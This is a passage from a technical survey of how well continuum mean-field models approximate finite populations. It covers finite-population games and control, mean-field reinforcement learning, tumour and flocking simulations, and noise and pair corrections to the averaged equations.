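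Games without a fixed end have the same problem when agents care about the distant future. If agents discount rewards by a factor γ per step, the gain from deviating can shrink as slowly as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.99, increasing the population from a thousand to a million reduces that bound by only 10%. Yardim and colleagues also prove that finding a continuum equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general N-player game, so using the continuum model does not always save computation.

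### Carrying out a planner's solution

For mean-field control, *Continuous-Time Mean Field Markov Decision Models* (Bäuerle and Höfer, 2023) proves that a planner who applies the continuum solution to N agents comes within order 1/√N of the continuum value over a fixed period. The proof uses Gronwall's inequality, as the coupling proof does. In one test, a planner decides when to repair broken machines over four units of time. The best plan is to repair nothing at first, then keep half the machines working, and stop repairs about 0.7 units before the end. The average reward over ten simulated runs with 1,000 machines was 3.436, 0.7% below the continuum value of 3.460.

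That plan was a timetable set in advance. A planner could instead use a feedback rule, which gives the best action for each state of the population. In the continuum the two give the same result, but Bäuerle and Höfer found a case where they differ for 1,400 agents. The agents pass through two lines that share capacity. When at least 0.01% of the population is at a late stage of one line, those agents have priority over the other line. In the continuum, the share can stay at that threshold while both lines move. Among 1,400 agents, 0.01% is a seventh of an agent, so a single agent at the late stage blocks the other line. The simulated population followed the continuum path under the timetable but departed from it under the feedback rule.

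A timetable also has a weakness, because it does not account for shocks that hit everyone. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on learning methods for control, uses a model with such shocks, called common noise, to clarify the roles of the two kinds of policy.

Optimal plans can also become rougher as N grows. Bonnet and Rossi (2021), in *Variance Optimization and Control Regularity for Mean-Field Dynamics*, exactly solve a problem in which a planner spreads out N agents along a line. The agents start evenly spaced between −1 and 1 and can move at speeds up to 1, and the planner weighs their final variance against a penalty on effort. If the penalty is large, each agent's best speed is proportional to its distance from the centre, up to the speed limit. If the penalty is small relative to the time available, every agent should move outwards at full speed. The two agents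 nearest the centre then move in opposite directions, even though they start only 2/(N − 1) apart.

The Lipschitz constant of the best velocity at time t is in this case

(N − 1)/(1 + t(N − 1))

At the start, the Lipschitz constant L of the optimal velocity is 99 for a hundred agents and 999,999 for a million, and the continuum problem has no optimal velocity with a finite Lipschitz constant. Error bounds that contain e^(LT) are useless here. L falls as the gap opens, and by t = 0.1 it is below 10 for any N. When the planner wants to gather the agents instead of spreading them, the optimal velocity stays smooth for any number of agents.

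### Large players and unlike players

A central bank or a dominant online platform is too large to treat as part of a density. In the bank-run example, the choice of a client with 10% of the deposits determines whether about 93% or about 7% of the small clients withdraw, however many small clients there are. The agent of weight 0.1 had the same effect on the majority-followers.

A mean-field game with such a major player includes her state as a separate variable in both equations. The small agents then need a forecast for each course of action she might take. She chooses her actions knowing how they will respond, whereas each small agent still treats the population as given.

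Agents can also be small but unlike each other. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, divide such a population into groups and replace each group with a continuum of identical average agents. Their example is a market of firms with different production and storage costs. Their bound on how far the result is from an equilibrium of the original game has two terms, one for the finite size of the groups and one for the differences within them. Using more groups reduces the second term but increases the first. For example, splitting 1,000 firms into ten equal groups raises 1/√N, where N is the number of firms in a group, from about 3% to 10%. When the population is large enough for the second term to dominate, k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar data points, gives the best division.

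### Learning from a sample of the population

In reinforcement learning, agents improve their strategies by trial and error. A simple method uses a table to store the expected reward of each action in each state. For n agents with two states and two actions each, the table has 4ⁿ entries, or about 10⁶⁰² for a thousand agents. If the agents are exchangeable, the method only has to track how many agents are in each state and taking each action. The table then has on the order of n⁴ entries, or 10¹² for a thousand agents, which is still too many for most purposes.

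Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simplify learning by using only k of the n local agents. Their model also has one global agent, which acts as a major player and shares its reward with the local agents. The method learns a strategy as if the k agents were the whole population. When the strategy is used, the global agent draws a new sample of k local agents at every step, and each local agent also bases its action on a sample. The loss compared with the best possible strategy is at most of order 1/√k, whatever n is. Drawing new samples also prevents the lasting correlations between neighbours that make averaging inaccurate on a sparse network.

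A small sample takes little computation but is inaccurate. At k = 10, the table has on the order of 10,000 entries, but 1/√k is 0.32. Halving the error requires a sample four times as large and, with four combinations of state and action, a table 256 times as large. In experiments by Anand and colleagues, strategies improved steadily as k approached n.

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, further restrict what the agents know. The global agent sees k local agents, and each local agent sees only itself and the global agent. The method alternates between improving the global agent's strategy and improving the strategy that the local agents share, and it reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√k. This guarantee is weaker than near-optimality, because changing both strategies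 together might still bring a large improvement.

Tests of learning methods usually report exploitability, the most one agent could gain by deviating from the learned strategy. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) compares several methods on a simulated crowd in a concert room. With a mild penalty for crowding, the best method reached an exploitability of 0.0077 without noise and 0.00075 with noise after 1,000 updates. Methods that respond fully to the latest forecast kept oscillating, like the commuters on two roads. With a penalty ten times as large, the lowest exploitability without noise was about 0.53, nearly 70 times the value under the mild penalty.

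These figures measure how well a method solves the continuum game, and applying the solution to a finite population could add further error. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of standard test problems for such methods, also evaluates solutions within the continuum. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a method intended for thousands of agents, estimates exploitability in a finite population by training three alternative strategies for one agent against the other N − 1. The largest gain among the three is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better strategy might gain more. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) separates the effects of population size and sample size in a one-step routing problem. Testing the 1/√N rate itself would require measuring the exploitability of the same strategy at several values of N.

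### Retaliation, reputation and coalitions

In a continuum, a single agent's behaviour doesn't change the density, so other agents can't respond to it. Doncel and colleagues show the consequence in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two agents meet, each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector loses 0 and the cooperator loses 3. Suppose N agents cooperate as long as everyone does, and all switch to defection after a single agent defects. With future losses discounted at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, each agent loses a total of 2 by cooperating. In a large population, a defector loses less at first but more once the others defect, for a total of at least 2.67, so cooperation is an equilibrium. In the continuum, the only equilibrium is universal defection, in which each agent loses 4.

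The threat works because the agents react when the distribution changes by one part in N, the kind of discontinuity that also prevented propagation of chaos in Gottlieb's example. The threat requires near-perfect observation. If each of 1,000 agents defects by accident with a probability of 0.1% per round, cooperation has a 63% chance of collapsing in the first round. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) proves more generally that if the signals players receive hardly change when one player acts differently, every equilibrium of the repeated game stays close to equilibria of a single round. Leaving out retaliation is therefore reasonable for a large, anonymous crowd, but not for a dozen sellers who can see each other's prices.

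Retaliation can also survive in a large population if agents deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) reviews theorems of this kind for players who observe their neighbours' moves and can communicate. A single density over individual states cannot describe threats of retaliation, because it does not record who has dealt with whom.

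Reputation is easier to add back to a continuum model. Each agent's state can include its record, and the density then gives the share of agents with each record. However, records do not guarantee cooperation. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who meet at random and choose which parts of their past to disclose. Because they can withhold the unfavourable parts, players who live long enough almost never cooperate in any equilibrium.

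The theorem on approximate equilibria limits only what one agent can gain by acting alone, so it does not cover coalitions. On the fast and slow roads, all commuters could cut their average cost from 1 to 0.75 by agreeing to take turns on the slow road, although no one gains by switching to it alone. In the bank run, Nutz and colleagues obtain the different exact equilibria by letting groups of clients withdraw together or stay, but they do not model how a group reaches its decision. A modeller can treat a coalition with a fixed share of the population as a major player, but must specify in advance who belongs to it.

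## Simulations that compare agents with their continuum equations

A researcher can simulate the same rules with separate agents and with a continuum equation, then vary the number of agents, their density or the noise. Because both simulations use the same rules and starting state, any mismatch beyond numerical error comes from averaging over the agents. Such a mismatch proves that the equation fails for those rules, but even perfect agreement is no evidence that real cells, birds or traders follow them.

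*Random walk models in the life sciences* (Plank, Simpson and Baker, 2025) simulates 1,071 agents that start in the middle of a grid 201 sites wide and 51 high. Each agent hops at random 200 times, and the paper compares the average density in each column with the diffusion equation. The agents' profile follows the equation's smooth curve, with visible jitter. In the middle columns, where about 0.7 agents are expected per site, the average over 51 sites has a random error of roughly 17%. A grid a hundred times as tall, or an average over a hundred runs, would cut that error to under 2%.

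If agents do not interact, using a larger grid has the same effect as averaging over more runs. But averaging over runs of interacting agents can hide behavior that occurs in every run, as it does when agents that follow the majority start out evenly split. A fair comparison therefore needs single runs as well as averages.

### Growing tissues

Simulations and continuum equations can agree very closely when there are many agents at each place. Carrillo, Lorenzi and Macfarlane (2025), in *Spatial Segregation Across Travelling Fronts in Individual-Based and Continuum Models*, simulated cells on a line that move only towards lower pressure. One type of cell divides, more slowly as the pressure rises, and the others move more easily but do not divide. The front of the growing tissue advances at a speed of 0.42 with three types and 0.35 with four, in both the simulation and the equations. A site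 filled to the pressure limit by dividing cells holds about 4,000 of them, so chance variation there is under 2%, and averaging ten runs reduced it further. The small remaining discrepancies are near the borders between cell types, where the density changes sharply and chance has more effect.

*Agent-Based and Continuum Models for Spatial Dynamics of Infection by Oncolytic Viruses* (Morselli, Delitala and Frascoli, 2023) studies viruses that infect and kill tumour cells. In its first model, cells wander at random, uninfected cells divide until the tissue is full, and infected cells infect others on contact and then die. The continuum equation predicts that the tumour's edge advances at 3.7 micrometres an hour and the infection behind it at 6.7, so the infection catches up. The agent simulation gave the same result at 10,000 cells per square millimetre. With a tenth as many cells, the infected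 region became ragged, but the equation still correctly predicted whether the infection would reach the edge.

### Fractions of an agent

A population of whole agents cannot recover once it reaches zero, but a density can recover from any positive value, however small. If the expected number of infected cells in a region falls to 0.01, at most 1% of simulation runs have any infected cell there, yet in the continuum equation the 0.01 can still grow.

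Morselli and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when they combined the smaller number of cells with a weaker virus. In the continuum equation, the density of infected cells settles at about 39 per square millimetre after oscillations that dip below that level, but in the agent simulation the infection soon died out.

The disagreement was more serious when cells could move only towards lower pressure. If the virus starts in the centre of the tumour, both models predict that the treatment will fail. Infected cells die, the pressure in the centre drops, and the remaining infected cells cannot move outwards against the gradient. If the virus starts throughout the tumour, the equation predicts that a very low density of infected cells will keep up with the advancing edge, so the treatment at least partly succeeds. In the agent model, the infection stalls and the tumour keeps growing.

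Part of the cause is that there are too few infected cells at the edge for the equation to be accurate. Also, where uninfected cells by chance multiply a little faster than average, they raise the pressure, which keeps infected cells out and lets the uninfected ones multiply further. The equation leaves out the chance variation that starts this process. When Morselli and colleagues raised the density in one dimension to 100,000 cells per millimetre, a hundred times their standard value, the infection still stalled, but later. In two dimensions, the two models agreed at 100,000 cells per square millimetre once infected cells also lived five times as long. Morselli and colleagues consider such densities biologically unrealistic.

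### Life around chance clusters

In the tumour model, whole agents died out where a density survived. The opposite can also happen. In 2000, Shnerb, Louzoun and colleagues, in *The importance of being discrete*, described two kinds of agent on a grid. Agents of type A live forever and wander at random. Agents of type B also wander, die at rate μ, and divide at rate λ when they share a site with an A. If n_A is the average number of A's per site, the averaged equation for the density of B is

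∂n_B/∂t = D_B ∇²n_B + (λn_A − μ) n_B

It predicts extinction whenever λn_A < μ. In the simulations, B multiplied under exactly those conditions.

The reason is easiest to see when nothing moves. Suppose one site in ten holds an A, every site starts with the same number of B's, λ = 5 and μ = 1. The average growth rate is 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so the continuum equation predicts that 37% of the B's remain after two units of time. But the number of B's grows at rate 4 on sites with an A and shrinks at rate 1 on the others. After two units, the expected total is about 300 times its starting value, with nearly all the B's on the sites with an A.

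Louzoun, Solomon and colleagues, in *Microscopic Discrete Proliferating Components Cause the Self-Organized Emergence of Macroscopic Adaptive Features*, trace the error to a single step. New B's appear in proportion to the product of A and B at each site, averaged over all sites. The equation uses the product of the two averages instead, which would be correct only if A and B were independent, but B is concentrated where there is an A.

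Movement weakens the effect but need not remove it. Shnerb and colleagues estimate that on a d-dimensional grid, the colony around a single A grows at the rate

λ − μ − 2dD_B − 2dD_A ln(λ/D_B)

The term 2dD_B is the rate at which B's are lost by hopping away. The last term arises because A jumps 2dD_A times per unit of time, each time to a site where B is rarer by a factor of about λ/D_B. In two dimensions with D_B = 0.25 and D_A = 0.1, the colony in the example grows at a rate of 5 − 1 − 1 − 1.2 = 1.8. If A jumped more than about once per unit of time, an isolated colony would shrink.

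Even then B can survive, because colonies merge and large ones are more stable. Shnerb and colleagues use a calculation that averages over larger and larger scales to conclude that in one or two dimensions B always survives if the area is large enough. In three dimensions λ must also exceed a minimum. B went extinct on a grid four times smaller than the one where it had thrived with the same parameters.

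In this model, adding agents by enlarging the area makes the continuum equation less accurate, because a larger area contains more unusually favourable places. Having more catalysts (A) on each site, each with a weaker effect, would help, as would faster mixing. Louzoun and colleagues advise using averaged equations only when agents spread much faster than they multiply. They also tested a method that takes less computation than a full simulation. It keeps the actual positions of the catalysts and uses a separate equation for the multiplying agents (B) at each site. This reproduced most of the full simulation's results, so the uneven distribution of catalysts matters here, not the fact that B's come in whole numbers.

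Unlimited growth is unrealistic, so Louzoun and colleagues added competition for space. B then forms crowded islands in otherwise empty space, again under conditions where the averaged equation predicts extinction. Shnerb and colleagues suggest that species, markets and the origin of life could depend on this mechanism, but they offer no measurements of these.

Clusters can form without any catalyst. *The remarkable discreteness of being* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) considers organisms that wander at random and give birth and die at equal rates. The averaged equation is plain diffusion, which smooths out any unevenness. Clusters still form because organisms are born next to their parents but die anywhere. If births and deaths both occur once per unit of time per organism, 90% of family lines have died out after nine units, and the surviving lines have ten members on average. Wandering slows the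 clumping on a line or a surface but never stops it.

The equation exactly predicts the density averaged over many runs, which stays uniform, but hardly any single run stays uniform. Houchmandzadeh tested the prediction on about 70,000 amoebae in a dish after about seven generations. He divided the dish into squares 0.7 mm wide and found that the variance of the number per square was about 40 times the mean, whereas the two would be equal if the organisms were scattered at random. The spatial pattern matched the theory with birth, death and movement rates that he had measured separately, which makes this a much stronger test than simulation alone. He warns that many natural clusters have other causes, such as patchy habitats.

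### Cycles sustained by chance

Populations of predators and prey often rise and fall in cycles. The simplest equations for them, Vito Volterra's, predict that the cycles die away when the prey compete for space. Ecologists usually add another mechanism to keep the cycles going, such as predators that stop hunting when full. *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (McKane and Newman, 2005) showed that a finite population can cycle without such a mechanism.

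McKane and Newman's model has N places, each of which holds a predator, a prey animal or nothing. Prey reproduce into empty places, predators die at a constant rate, and a predator that meets a prey animal eats it and sometimes reproduces. With the rates chosen for the simulation, Volterra's equations settle at 41% predators and 10% prey, and each swing on the way there is about a third as large as the one before. McKane and Newman ran the simulation 500 times with N = 3,200. The average of the runs was almost indistinguishable from the solution of the equations, but a typical single run kept cycling with large swings. The runs reach their peaks at different times, so the cycles cancel in the average.

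Random births and deaths constantly push the population away from equilibrium, and each disturbance starts new oscillations before the last have faded. The disturbances have no regular rhythm, but the population responds most strongly to the part of them that matches its natural period, here about 21 units of time. McKane and Newman's formulas imply that the number of prey varies by about 15% around its mean of 320, compared with about 5% if each place were filled independently. The variation still shrinks as 1/√N, but reducing it to 1% would take about 700,000 places.

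Lugo and McKane (2008), in *Quasi-cycles in a spatial predator-prey model*, found the same effect when the animals occupy a landscape, and *Beyond Diagonal Noise* (2026) lists extensions to systems with several species. These results don't establish that chance drives the cycles ecologists observe, since a model with satiated predators also produces cycles. The two explanations can be tested by comparing populations of different sizes, because chance-driven cycles should be relatively smaller in larger populations, whereas cycles predicted by the averaged equation should keep their relative size.

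### The onset of order in the Vicsek model

Simulations of agents can also mislead if they are too small. The best-known case is the flocking model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995. Each agent moves a fixed distance per step. Its new direction is the average direction of all agents within distance 1, itself included, plus a random error. The order parameter is the length of the average of all the agents' direction vectors, which is 1 if they all move the same way and near 0 if their directions are random.

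Vicsek and colleagues found that as they lowered the noise, order grew smoothly from zero, as it does in the majority-following model when β passes 1. Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, questioned this after changing the rule so that agents misjudge their neighbours' directions instead of making a mistake when they turn. With about 2,000 agents, order appeared in a jump under the new rule but still grew smoothly under the original one. They then simulated the original rule in much larger systems and found the jump there too. With about 33,000 agents close to the threshold, the order parameter was usually either high or low and seldom in between, as one expects if the system switches between two distinct states.

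In the ordered state just past the threshold, the agents gather in dense bands that move through a sparse, disordered background. Agents in dense regions align better because they have more neighbours to average over, and an aligned group picks up stray agents as it moves. A simulation box can be too small to hold a band. *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015) explains that the true behaviour appears only when the box is well above a certain crossover size, and that researchers took a decade to discover the bands.

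Vicsek's group and another team disputed the jump at the onset of collective motion. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007) responded with more comprehensive simulations. By 2015 the consensus favoured the jump, partly because hydrodynamic equations that let the density vary supported it. The smooth onset seen in small simulations was a finite-size effect. A model that assumes a uniform density would have agreed with those simulations for the wrong reason.

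*Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024) reports that the bands also form in large systems whose agents align with their k nearest neighbours, even though each agent then follows the same number of neighbours however crowded the place. No bands appeared when agents aligned instead with those in adjoining cells of a Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point of space to the nearest agent. The paper's theory predicts bands there too, but probably only in systems larger than anyone has simulated.

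### Tests of the predicted exponents

At lower noise the bands give way to a flock of roughly even density, which Toner and Tu's equations describe. The equations predict that the number of agents in a region varies far more than it would if the agents were independent. The variance of this number should grow as n^(8/5), where n is its mean, instead of as n. Counting a hundred times as many agents then reduces the relative error only by a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 for independent agents. *Dry, aligning, dilute, active matter* (2019) reports Vicsek simulations, in boxes up to 1,024 units wide, that fit this exponent.

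Larger simulations agreed less well with the theory. *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks* (2019) confirmed that correlations fall off as powers of distance, but measured exponents that differ significantly from the values Toner and Tu predicted in 1995. The clearest difference is in the shape of disturbances. Toner and Tu expected a disturbance of width W across the flight direction to have a length proportional to W^ζ along it, with ζ = 3/5 in two dimensions. Beyond a crossover scale too large for smaller simulations to reach, the simulated flocks were only weakly anisotropic, so ζ is close to 1.

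Several new theories fit the data. *A new universality class describes Vicsek's flocking phase in physical dimensions* (Jentsch and Lee, 2024) finds that, in two dimensions, ζ = 0.975 and z, the exponent that governs how long disturbances last, is 1.325. *Comment on "A new universality class"* (2024) defends a rival calculation that gives ζ = 1 and z = 4/3, and compares both calculations with data from a box 8,000 units wide. *Dynamic Scaling of Two-Dimensional Polar Flocks* (2024) also derives exact exponents that agree with the measured ones.

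Simulations seem unlikely to distinguish values this close, because a disturbance ten times as wide lasts 21.1 times as long if z = 1.325 and 21.5 times as long if z = 4/3. The data do exclude Toner and Tu's value of 6/5. *Minimum scaling model and exact exponents for the Nambu-Goldstone modes in the Vicsek Model* (2024) reports that the present data cannot separate the competing theories in three dimensions either. A good fit also does not settle the dispute, described earlier, over the symmetries that some of the newer calculations assume.

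### Can a small disturbance reverse a large flock?

Theories of the ordered state usually assume small, smooth disturbances in a space without obstacles. In *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021) placed one fixed disc in a flock of about two million Vicsek agents. The disc was 22 units across and covered less than 0.04% of the area. Occasionally, a dense clump of agents moving against the flow formed behind it. Other agents joined the clump, which grew into a band that crossed the whole system and reversed the flock's direction.

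In a system 16 times as large, the bands collided and set off new ones, and the flock almost never recovered an even, ordered state. The average order kept falling as the system grew. Codina and colleagues extrapolate that a single obstacle would destroy the order of an infinite flock at these noise levels.

Whether the flock reverses depends on the noise level. Order first appears at a noise of about 0.65, and the evenly spread flock exists below about 0.56. Reversals were most frequent near 0.5 and became extremely rare at lower values. To test lower noise, Codina and colleagues inserted a round group of agents facing the wrong way. A large and dense enough group could still reverse the flock down to a noise of about 0.40, but below that no group reversed it, however dense.

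Codina and colleagues then tried the same test on continuum equations. In the standard Toner–Tu equations, the reversed group always split into two wings and faded away. They also used the Boltzmann equation for aligning agents, with the distribution of directions expanded in harmonics. Reversals appeared when they kept four harmonics instead of the two in the usual closure, but again only above a certain noise level. A deterministic equation with more harmonics reproduces the reversal, so the standard equations fail here because of their closure, not because the flock is finite.

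Flocks whose agents can move in only two opposite directions are more fragile. *Metastability of Discrete-Symmetry Flocks* (2023) shows that if a large enough droplet of agents moving the opposite way appears in such a flock, it always grows. In very large systems these droplets also form by chance, so long-range order cannot last even without an obstacle.

Granek, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks*, explain why a flock is more stable when its agents can move in any direction. Where two opposite streams meet, agents limited to two directions must pass through a state of no common motion, while agents that can turn freely may instead veer sideways together. Alignment amplifies this sideways motion, which tears the front of the droplet apart. The front survives if it moves on before the sideways motion has grown, which happens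 when the noise is high and alignment is therefore weak.

For a reversed band that spans the whole system, and for slow agents, Granek and colleagues calculate that the band breaks up when the noise T is below

T_c = 1/2 − Pe/8, where Pe = v²/(γD)

Here v is the agents' speed, γ the rate at which they align and D the strength of their random motion. Order first appears at T = 1/2, so at Pe = 0.4 a reversed band can survive only between T = 0.45 and T = 0.5. Droplets are more fragile than bands and need somewhat higher noise to survive. In simulations of about nine million agents with Pe = 3, which is too large for the formula to apply, a droplet with 4% as many agents as the flock took over at T = 0.34, but one with more than a third as many evaporated at T = 0.31.

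Low noise therefore seems to protect a flock whose members can turn freely, at least against the disturbances tried so far. At higher noise, the outcome for a very large flock is less certain. Codina and colleagues ask whether the chaos of colliding bands could sustain itself after the obstacle is gone, and expect that answering this would require extremely large simulations.

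## Equations that put finite numbers back

In McKane and Newman's simulations, individual populations of predators and prey kept cycling while the averaged equation settled to a steady state. A modeller who wants the cycles can add noise to the averaged equation, keep track of pairs of agents, or follow a few agents individually and average the rest, instead of following every animal.

### Average plus noise

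For N exchangeable agents with finitely many possible states, Gast (2019), in *Mean field approximation for (relatively) small populations*, writes the random deviation from the continuum limit as a separate term,

X(t) ≈ x(t) + G(t)/√N

and credits the result to the mathematician Thomas Kurtz. Here X is the share of agents in each state, x solves the continuum equation, and G is random with a bell-curve distribution. Physicists call this approach the system-size expansion, and McKane and Newman used it to calculate the size of their cycles.

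For the majority-followers with β below 1, the calculation takes a few lines. Near an even split, each step changes m by 2/N with probability ½. With N steps per unit of time, the random part of m gains a variance of N × ½ × (2/N)² = 2/N per unit of time. The continuum equation meanwhile pulls m back towards zero at the rate (1 − β)m, so

dm/dt = −(1 − β)m + √(2/N) ξ(t)

where ξ is white noise, a stream of independent random pushes. The variance s of m then obeys ds/dt = −2(1 − β)s + 2/N, and it settles at

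s = 1/(N(1 − β))

For β = 0.8, the approximation gives m a standard deviation of 0.22 at N = 100 and 0.02 at N = 10,000. The exact long-run probabilities give 0.21 at N = 100, so the approximation is already good at that size. A hundred agents who ignored each other would give 0.10, so conformity makes m vary as much as it would with only twenty independent agents.

For a hundred agents at β = 1.5, the same method gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 around m = 0.86, but it leaves out the rare crossings to negative m.

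At β = 1 the formula gives an infinite variance, because only the weak pull −m³/3 is left:

dm/dt = −m³/3 + √(2/N) ξ(t)

In the long run, the probability of each m is proportional to e^(−Nm⁴/12), so m has a standard deviation of about 1.08 N^(−1/4). That is 0.34 for a hundred agents and 0.11 for ten thousand, so a hundredfold increase in N reduces the fluctuations only about threefold. They also last longer, for a time of order √N. *A Dynamical Curie-Weiss Model of SOC* (2015) proves the same two scalings for a related model that drives itself to its critical point.

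The linear formula fails before β reaches 1. For a hundred agents at β = 0.95, it predicts fluctuations of 0.45, more than the true value at β = 1, although weaker conformity should mean smaller fluctuations. Differences between agents also affect critical fluctuations. According to *Synchronization and spin-flop transitions for a mean-field XY model in random field* (2015), random differences in a Curie–Weiss model make these fluctuations evolve over a time of order N^(1/4) instead of N^(1/2).

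If the agents' rule is unknown, researchers can estimate both the average motion and the noise from recordings of the group. *Discovering mesoscopic descriptions of collective movement with neural stochastic modelling* (Pratiush, Nabeel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated groups of 30 agents, for which the correct equation is known. Each agent sometimes turned at random and sometimes copied others. The fitted equations had the right general form, including when noise creates the alignment. They closely reproduced how often each level of alignment occurred, but their estimate of how long alignment lasted was off by 28% when agents copied one other agent and by 4% when they copied more than one.

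### A correction to the average

*A Refined Mean Field Approximation* (Gast and Van Houdt, 2018) gives a general way to compute the 1/N shift described earlier in the average over many runs, and adds it to the continuum prediction.

One of Gast's examples concerns people who are either informed or out of date. If x is the informed share, an out-of-date person becomes informed at rate 1 + x, and an informed person goes out of date at rate 1. The continuum equation is

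dx/dt = (1 − x)(1 + x) − x = 1 − x − x²

and it settles at x = 0.618. The true equation for the mean contains the mean of x², which is larger than the square of the mean by the variance. Plain mean field ignores the variance. The refined version takes it from the system-size expansion, which here gives 0.276/N, and puts it back into the equation. The mean then shifts by −0.124/N. For ten people the refined prediction is 0.6057, the exact value is 0.6055, and plain mean field gives 0.6180.

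Gast also reports results for servers with queues. Each new job goes to the shorter of two queues picked at random, and jobs arrive at 90% of the rate the servers can handle. The table gives the average queue length.

| Servers | Simulation | Plain mean field | With 1/N term | With 1/N² term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2.80 | 2.353 | 2.751 | 2.805 |
| 20 | 2.566 | 2.353 | 2.552 | 2.565 |
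| 50 | 2.435 | 2.353 | 2.432 | 2.435 |

With ten servers, the 1/N term cuts the error from 16% to just under 2%. In several other applications, Gast and Van Houdt found that errors were often below 1% at N = 10. The simulations took between ten minutes and an hour, while the 1/N correction took 0.7 seconds and the next correction took 9 seconds. The correction can also account for details that disappear in the limit. For example, with ten servers, queues are shorter if the two picks must be different servers. The difference is 0.115 in simulation and 0.121 in the refined calculation, while plain mean field predicts no difference.

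For a model with d averages, the 1/N term requires about d² additional linear equations, and the 1/N² term about d⁴. If all the agents differ, each needs its own averages. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) proves that adding the 1/N term still reduces the error from order 1/N to order 1/N². But with fifty different agents that have two states each, there are 100 averages, so the 1/N term requires about 10,000 additional equations.

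The method corrects only averages over runs. It can fail badly when the continuum solution cycles forever, because the average over runs flattens, as it did for the predators and prey, and a small correction cannot make up the difference. Gast shows such a failure for 50 agents. According to *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018), the method can also fail for equations that have several stable outcomes or that approach their steady state more slowly than exponentially, as the majority-followers do at β = 1.

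### Noise in the density

Agents that move through space need noise at every place. For agents with independent noise of strength D, the physicists Kyozi Kawasaki and David Dean each arrived at

∂f/∂t = −∇·(f V) + D ∇²f + √(2D/N) ∇·(√f ξ)

where ξ is now white noise in space as well as time. The new term only moves agents between neighbouring places, so it conserves their number. It contains √f because the number of agents in a small region varies by about the square root of its mean.

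Dean's derivation makes no approximation, so the empirical measure of the N agents satisfies this equation exactly. Lehmann, Konarovskyi and von Renesse (2018) showed in *Dean-Kawasaki Dynamics* that, at least for independent agents, the equation has no other solutions. It has a solution only if N is a whole number and the population starts as N point masses, so there is none for N = 1,000.5 or for a smooth starting density.

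The problem comes from noise at very small distances. If a thousand agents are scattered uniformly at random over a line of length 1, a stretch of length 0.1 holds 100 agents on average, with a standard deviation of about 10% of that mean. A stretch of length 0.00001 holds 0.01 agents on average, with a standard deviation ten times the mean. The relative noise grows without limit as the stretches shrink, and no smooth density can vary like that.

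A computer does not resolve such distances, which makes the equation useful. In *The Dean-Kawasaki equation and the structure of density fluctuations*, Cornalba and Fischer (2021) put it on a grid whose cells hold more than one agent on average. For independent agents whose density stays above some positive minimum, they proved that the grid version gives accurate probabilities for smooth averages, such as the share of agents around a place. If the averages are smooth enough, the error from finite N can be of arbitrarily high order in 1/√N. The remaining error comes from the grid and from any negative densities. The system-size expansion bases the strength of its noise on the deterministic density instead of the current one, so its fluctuations have a relative error of order 1/√N, about 3% for a thousand agents. *Density fluctuations in weakly interacting particle systems via the Dean-Kawasaki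 equation* (2023) extends the result to agents that interact weakly through a smooth potential.

The noise can also push the computed density below zero where agents are scarce. In *On the role of positivity preservation for high order approximations*, Damnjanović, Djurdjevac and Perkowski (2026) measured how this affects accuracy for independent agents. The error for smooth averages falls faster than any power of 1/N if the starting density is above zero everywhere, but it can't fall that fast if the density is zero somewhere, which they prove with a one-dimensional example. A version with weaker noise, from *Weak error analysis for a nonlinear SPDE approximation of the Dean-Kawasaki equation* (2022), never goes negative. Its error bound is better in such cases in one or two dimensions, but worse where agents are plentiful. *A Hybrid Algorithm for Systems of Non-interacting Particles with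 an External Potential* (2024) instead switches to simulating separate agents wherever the density is low.

These theorems do not show how accurate the equation is when agents cluster and leave the space between clusters empty. Wehlitz, Sadeghi and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating particle-based clustering dynamics by stochastic PDEs*, simulated 1,000 agents on a ring, with attraction that weakens at close range. They ran the agent model and the noisy density equation 1,000 times each, starting with agents spread evenly. In both, about four clusters typically formed, then wandered and merged. In the longest runs, only one remained. The mean and spread of the number of clusters agreed closely throughout. Without noise, the equation never left the even state. If it started from an uneven state, clusters would form but then stay in place.

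The grid had 256 cells, with about four agents per cell on average and far fewer between clusters, so the equation worked well outside the conditions of the theorems. However, the test was one-dimensional and compared only statistics, because the two models received different random pushes. *From interacting agents to density-based modeling with stochastic PDEs* (Helfmann, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used the same kind of equation to model an innovation spreading among moving agents.

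### Keeping track of pairs

These methods help little with the ring of majority-followers, because the error there comes from treating neighbours as independent. A pair approximation adds an equation for the joint state of two neighbours.

Take the ring at β = 1.5 with opinions evenly split overall. Let c be the average product of two neighbours' opinions, which is 1 if neighbours always agree and 0 if they are independent. When an agent acts, its expected new opinion is γ = tanh 1.5 = 0.905 times the average of its two neighbours' opinions. Either member of a pair may act, and this gives

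dc/dt = γ(1 + c₂) − 2c

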